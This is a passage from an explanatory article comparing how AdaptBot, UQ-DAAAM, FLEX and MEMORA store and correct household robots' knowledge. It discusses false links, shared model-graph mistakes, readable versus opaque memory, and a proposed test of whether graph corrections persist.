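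With a person's help, the weaker GPT-3.5 did slightly better than GPT-4o at cooking and much better at cleaning. Singh and colleagues do not explain why. GPT-3.5's plans may have conflicted with the graph more often, so the program asked more questions and stored more answers. In the cleaning tasks, the graph gained 84 links with GPT-3.5 and 18 with GPT-4o. If that is the reason, a better model could leave gaps in the graph undiscovered because its plans seldom run into them.

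It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the stored facts. In the published algorithm, asking the person produces both new links and a revised plan for the current task, and the researchers assumed that the person was always right. A follow-up could repeat the same tasks with the enlarged graph and nobody to ask. If the scores stayed high, the gain could be attributed to the stored links.

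### Wrong links that AdaptBot could miss

The corrections in these tests added missing knowledge, and Singh and colleagues do not report removing a false link. Their design offers some protection against false links because the language model proposes the actions and the graph only checks them. The link (bleach, used for, rinse glasses) has no effect unless a plan involves rinsing glasses with bleach, which a current model is unlikely to suggest. But the substitution step is a weak point. If the plan calls for "cleaner" and the program looks for a narrower term in the graph, it could choose bleach.

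A false link can also block a good plan. If a link in the graph wrongly marks a loaf as impossible to slice, the program rejects the model's plan to slice it and requests another. The model may then produce a plan to tear the loaf by hand. That plan passes, so the program never prompts anyone to check the link, and the error stays in the graph. People are therefore less likely to learn of such errors when the model is good at finding alternatives.

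The check can't catch a mistake that the model and the graph share. Singh and colleagues mention that a language model might choose a fork to cut vegetables. If the graph also lists cutting as a use for forks, the plan passes and the robot tries it. According to the paper's text, the program asks a person for help if such failures persist. But the printed algorithm asks only about unknown objects and actions and stops after too many failed attempts, so a robot that followed it would never ask about the fork. Shared mistakes are more likely if a language model also wrote the graph, as in some of the projects audited earlier.

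### Correcting a description or a preference

Two systems developed at MIT in 2026 correct other kinds of error. UQ-DAAAM rewrites doubtful descriptions of objects in a robot's memory without human help. FLEX, developed with researchers at New York University, changes how a robot performs a task after someone types a complaint.

| System | What it corrects | How the error comes to light | What a person can inspect afterwards |
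|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptBot | Facts about kinds of object and about objects in one home | A plan does not match the graph, or an action fails | The links in the graph |
| UQ-DAAAM | The description of one object | Descriptions from different views disagree | The new description |
| FLEX | A preference about how to do a task | A person watches the robot and objects | The name and code of each feature |

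UQ-DAAAM builds on an earlier system, DAAAM, which attaches written descriptions to objects on a 3D map. According to MIT's *Could AI tell you where you left your keys?*, a language model then uses search tools to find the relevant descriptions and answer questions. DAAAM stored its captioning model's descriptions without checking them, so a poor view of an object could leave a wrong description on the map without any warning.

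In the new version, the captioning model describes each object from three views. Zhang, Gorlo and Carlone (2026), in *Remember with Confidence*, turn each description into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure how far the vectors spread apart. The score is the logarithm of the squared volume that the vectors span, so a higher score means more disagreement. With two descriptions and vectors of length 1, the squared area is 1 − *c*², where *c* is the similarity of the descriptions. "Window" and "air vent" might have a similarity of 0.3, for a score of ln(0.91), or about −0.09, while "window" and "dark-framed window" might have a similarity of 0.95, for a score of about −2.33. The program raises the score if the captioning model assigned low probabilities to its own words.

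If the score is above a threshold, the program selects up to two more images that the camera has already recorded, preferring ones in which the object is large and central. The captioning model describes the object again, and a language model merges all the descriptions, giving priority to the later ones. The first three captions of one object called it an air vent, a shop sign and a slatted structure, but it turned out to be a window.

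The researchers tested the system on recordings of outdoor routes containing 18,298 objects, and it took extra views of about a third of them. The share of questions about the scenes answered correctly using the robot's memory rose from 71 to 76 per cent. Taking the same number of extra views of randomly chosen objects raised it only to 72 per cent, so most of the gain came from choosing the right objects and images. The average error in locating things fell from 42 to 38 meters, but on the longest recordings it rose from 53 to 59 meters.

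Checking every description by hand would take about 51 hours at ten seconds each, which is a strong case for automation. But the program looks for disagreement, which is only a sign of error. It described a bike rack as a phone booth, and its uncertainty fell when it got a clearer view. Zhang and colleagues warn that several views can support the same mistake. A passer-by would recognize the bike rack and could correct the description, which is in ordinary language, but the program doesn't request human input. Zewe (2026), in *Clearing up a robot’s fuzzy memory*, suggests that the method could help household robots. Homes may bring different errors, such as confusing white powders in unlabeled jars, which look the same from every angle.

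FLEX, the system that broadened a complaint about a laptop to all electronics, depends on a person to notice the problem. After a complaint, a language model judges whether the features the robot measures already cover it. If not, the model names a new feature and writes the code to measure it. The model then broadens or removes features where necessary, and the robot learns from demonstrations how much weight to give each one.

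*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* reports that dividing the work into these steps helps. In a simulated test that required adding, broadening and removing features, FLEX scored 0.99 out of 1. The same language model scored 0.78 when it rewrote the whole list at once. Twelve people then tried FLEX and two simpler methods, typing a series of five corrections for each. They rated FLEX significantly better at understanding what they meant and at avoiding unintended changes than the method that only adds features.

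However, the researchers told the participants which preference to convey, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. Most people share that preference, and a language model can easily infer it from a short complaint. The paper acknowledges that FLEX breaks down on personal or counterintuitive preferences. A household most needs to explain those preferences, because a good model will often get the ordinary ones right without help.

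A developer can read FLEX's features and the code behind them, but the weights that the robot learns from demonstrations are harder to interpret. Other systems leave even less to inspect. *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses remarks such as "You should move closer to the cup" to update the neural network that controls the robot. The robot may stop making the mistake, but nobody can later find the correction in the network and undo it. *A new form of memory helps robots learn complex skills* (Shipps, 2026) describes a robot that stores its memory of its surroundings as similarly unreadable tokens, which a small model produces from video and spatial data. This makes the robot faster and more efficient, which gives developers a practical reason to give up readable records.

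### When the model and the graph disagree

The main argument for an editable graph is that corrections stay visible. Someone can check a correction a year later, and it still applies if the household replaces the language model with a newer one. AdaptBot started both of its models with the same graph. The main argument for relying on the language model is that it makes fewer crude mistakes. The simulated robot that tried to dust with a radio was following an embedding trained on corrupted facts, and a current language model would probably never generate that action.

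A correct graph does not guarantee a correct action, however. A family might record in the graph that it keeps bread in the refrigerator, while the language model's plans usually send the robot to the counter. If the program only adds this link to the model's instructions, the model may still produce a plan that goes to the counter. If the program checks the finished plan against the graph, as AdaptBot does, it can catch the mistake. The check does not change the model, though, so the same mistake may recur and have to be caught again.

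The check also works only for what the plan states and the graph can express. A program can look up the action and object in "slice the apple", but a model that controls a robot's arms directly might reach for the wrong knife without naming it. A rule such as "never use the good knife on frozen food" does not fit into a single link between two concepts.

An error can also return if a language model maintains the store. In *MEMORA* (Yu, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), a model builds written records of people's kitchens from first-person video. For each object it observes, the model decides whether to add a record, update one, delete one or do nothing. It chose to delete in 1.8 per cent of a sample of 37,648 decisions. If a person corrected a record, the model might change it back as soon as the video seemed to contradict the correction. The program could prevent this by marking human corrections and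 asking before it changes them, but the household would then have to answer a question whenever an object in a corrected record really did move.

Some evidence suggests that language models use what a robot has stored. Yu and colleagues report that MEMORA improved a score for plan quality by up to 16.6 per cent on tasks that went beyond what the videos showed. It also helped on questions the model had answered wrongly without any memory, although scores on those questions could not have fallen. In the simulated tests that included the cooking pot, 新智元 reports that a robot put blocks into a box in all four layouts when it had a record of its earlier actions, but in only two without it. In both failures, it kept repeating the same unsuccessful movement. Four layouts are too few for a reliable success rate, but the repetition suggests why the record helped.

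These results do not show what a model does when a fact stored in the graph contradicts what the model would reasonably predict. Researchers could test this directly with facts about a household that differ from the model's predictions, such as where the bread is. They would run the same task before and after correcting the graph and count how often the robot's behavior changed. They would repeat the task a few weeks later, and again with a different model, to see whether the old mistake came back.

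The test should also include false links, because a planner that obeys everything in the graph would bring back the problems described earlier. For locations and preferences, the graph should usually override the model, since the family knows its own home. If the graph places bread in the refrigerator, the robot should look there, even though this is unusual. But a link alone should not be enough to make it rinse glasses with bleach. For anything hazardous, the program could require support from both the model and the graph, and ask a person if they conflict.

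In a hypothetical example, the model approves 5 per cent of harmful actions and the graph approves 4 per cent. If their mistakes are independent, both approve only 0.2 per cent of harmful actions (0.05 × 0.04). In practice the figure would probably be higher, because the model and the graph can make the same mistakes. The family would also have to answer more questions about harmless actions that either the model or the graph had wrongly rejected.
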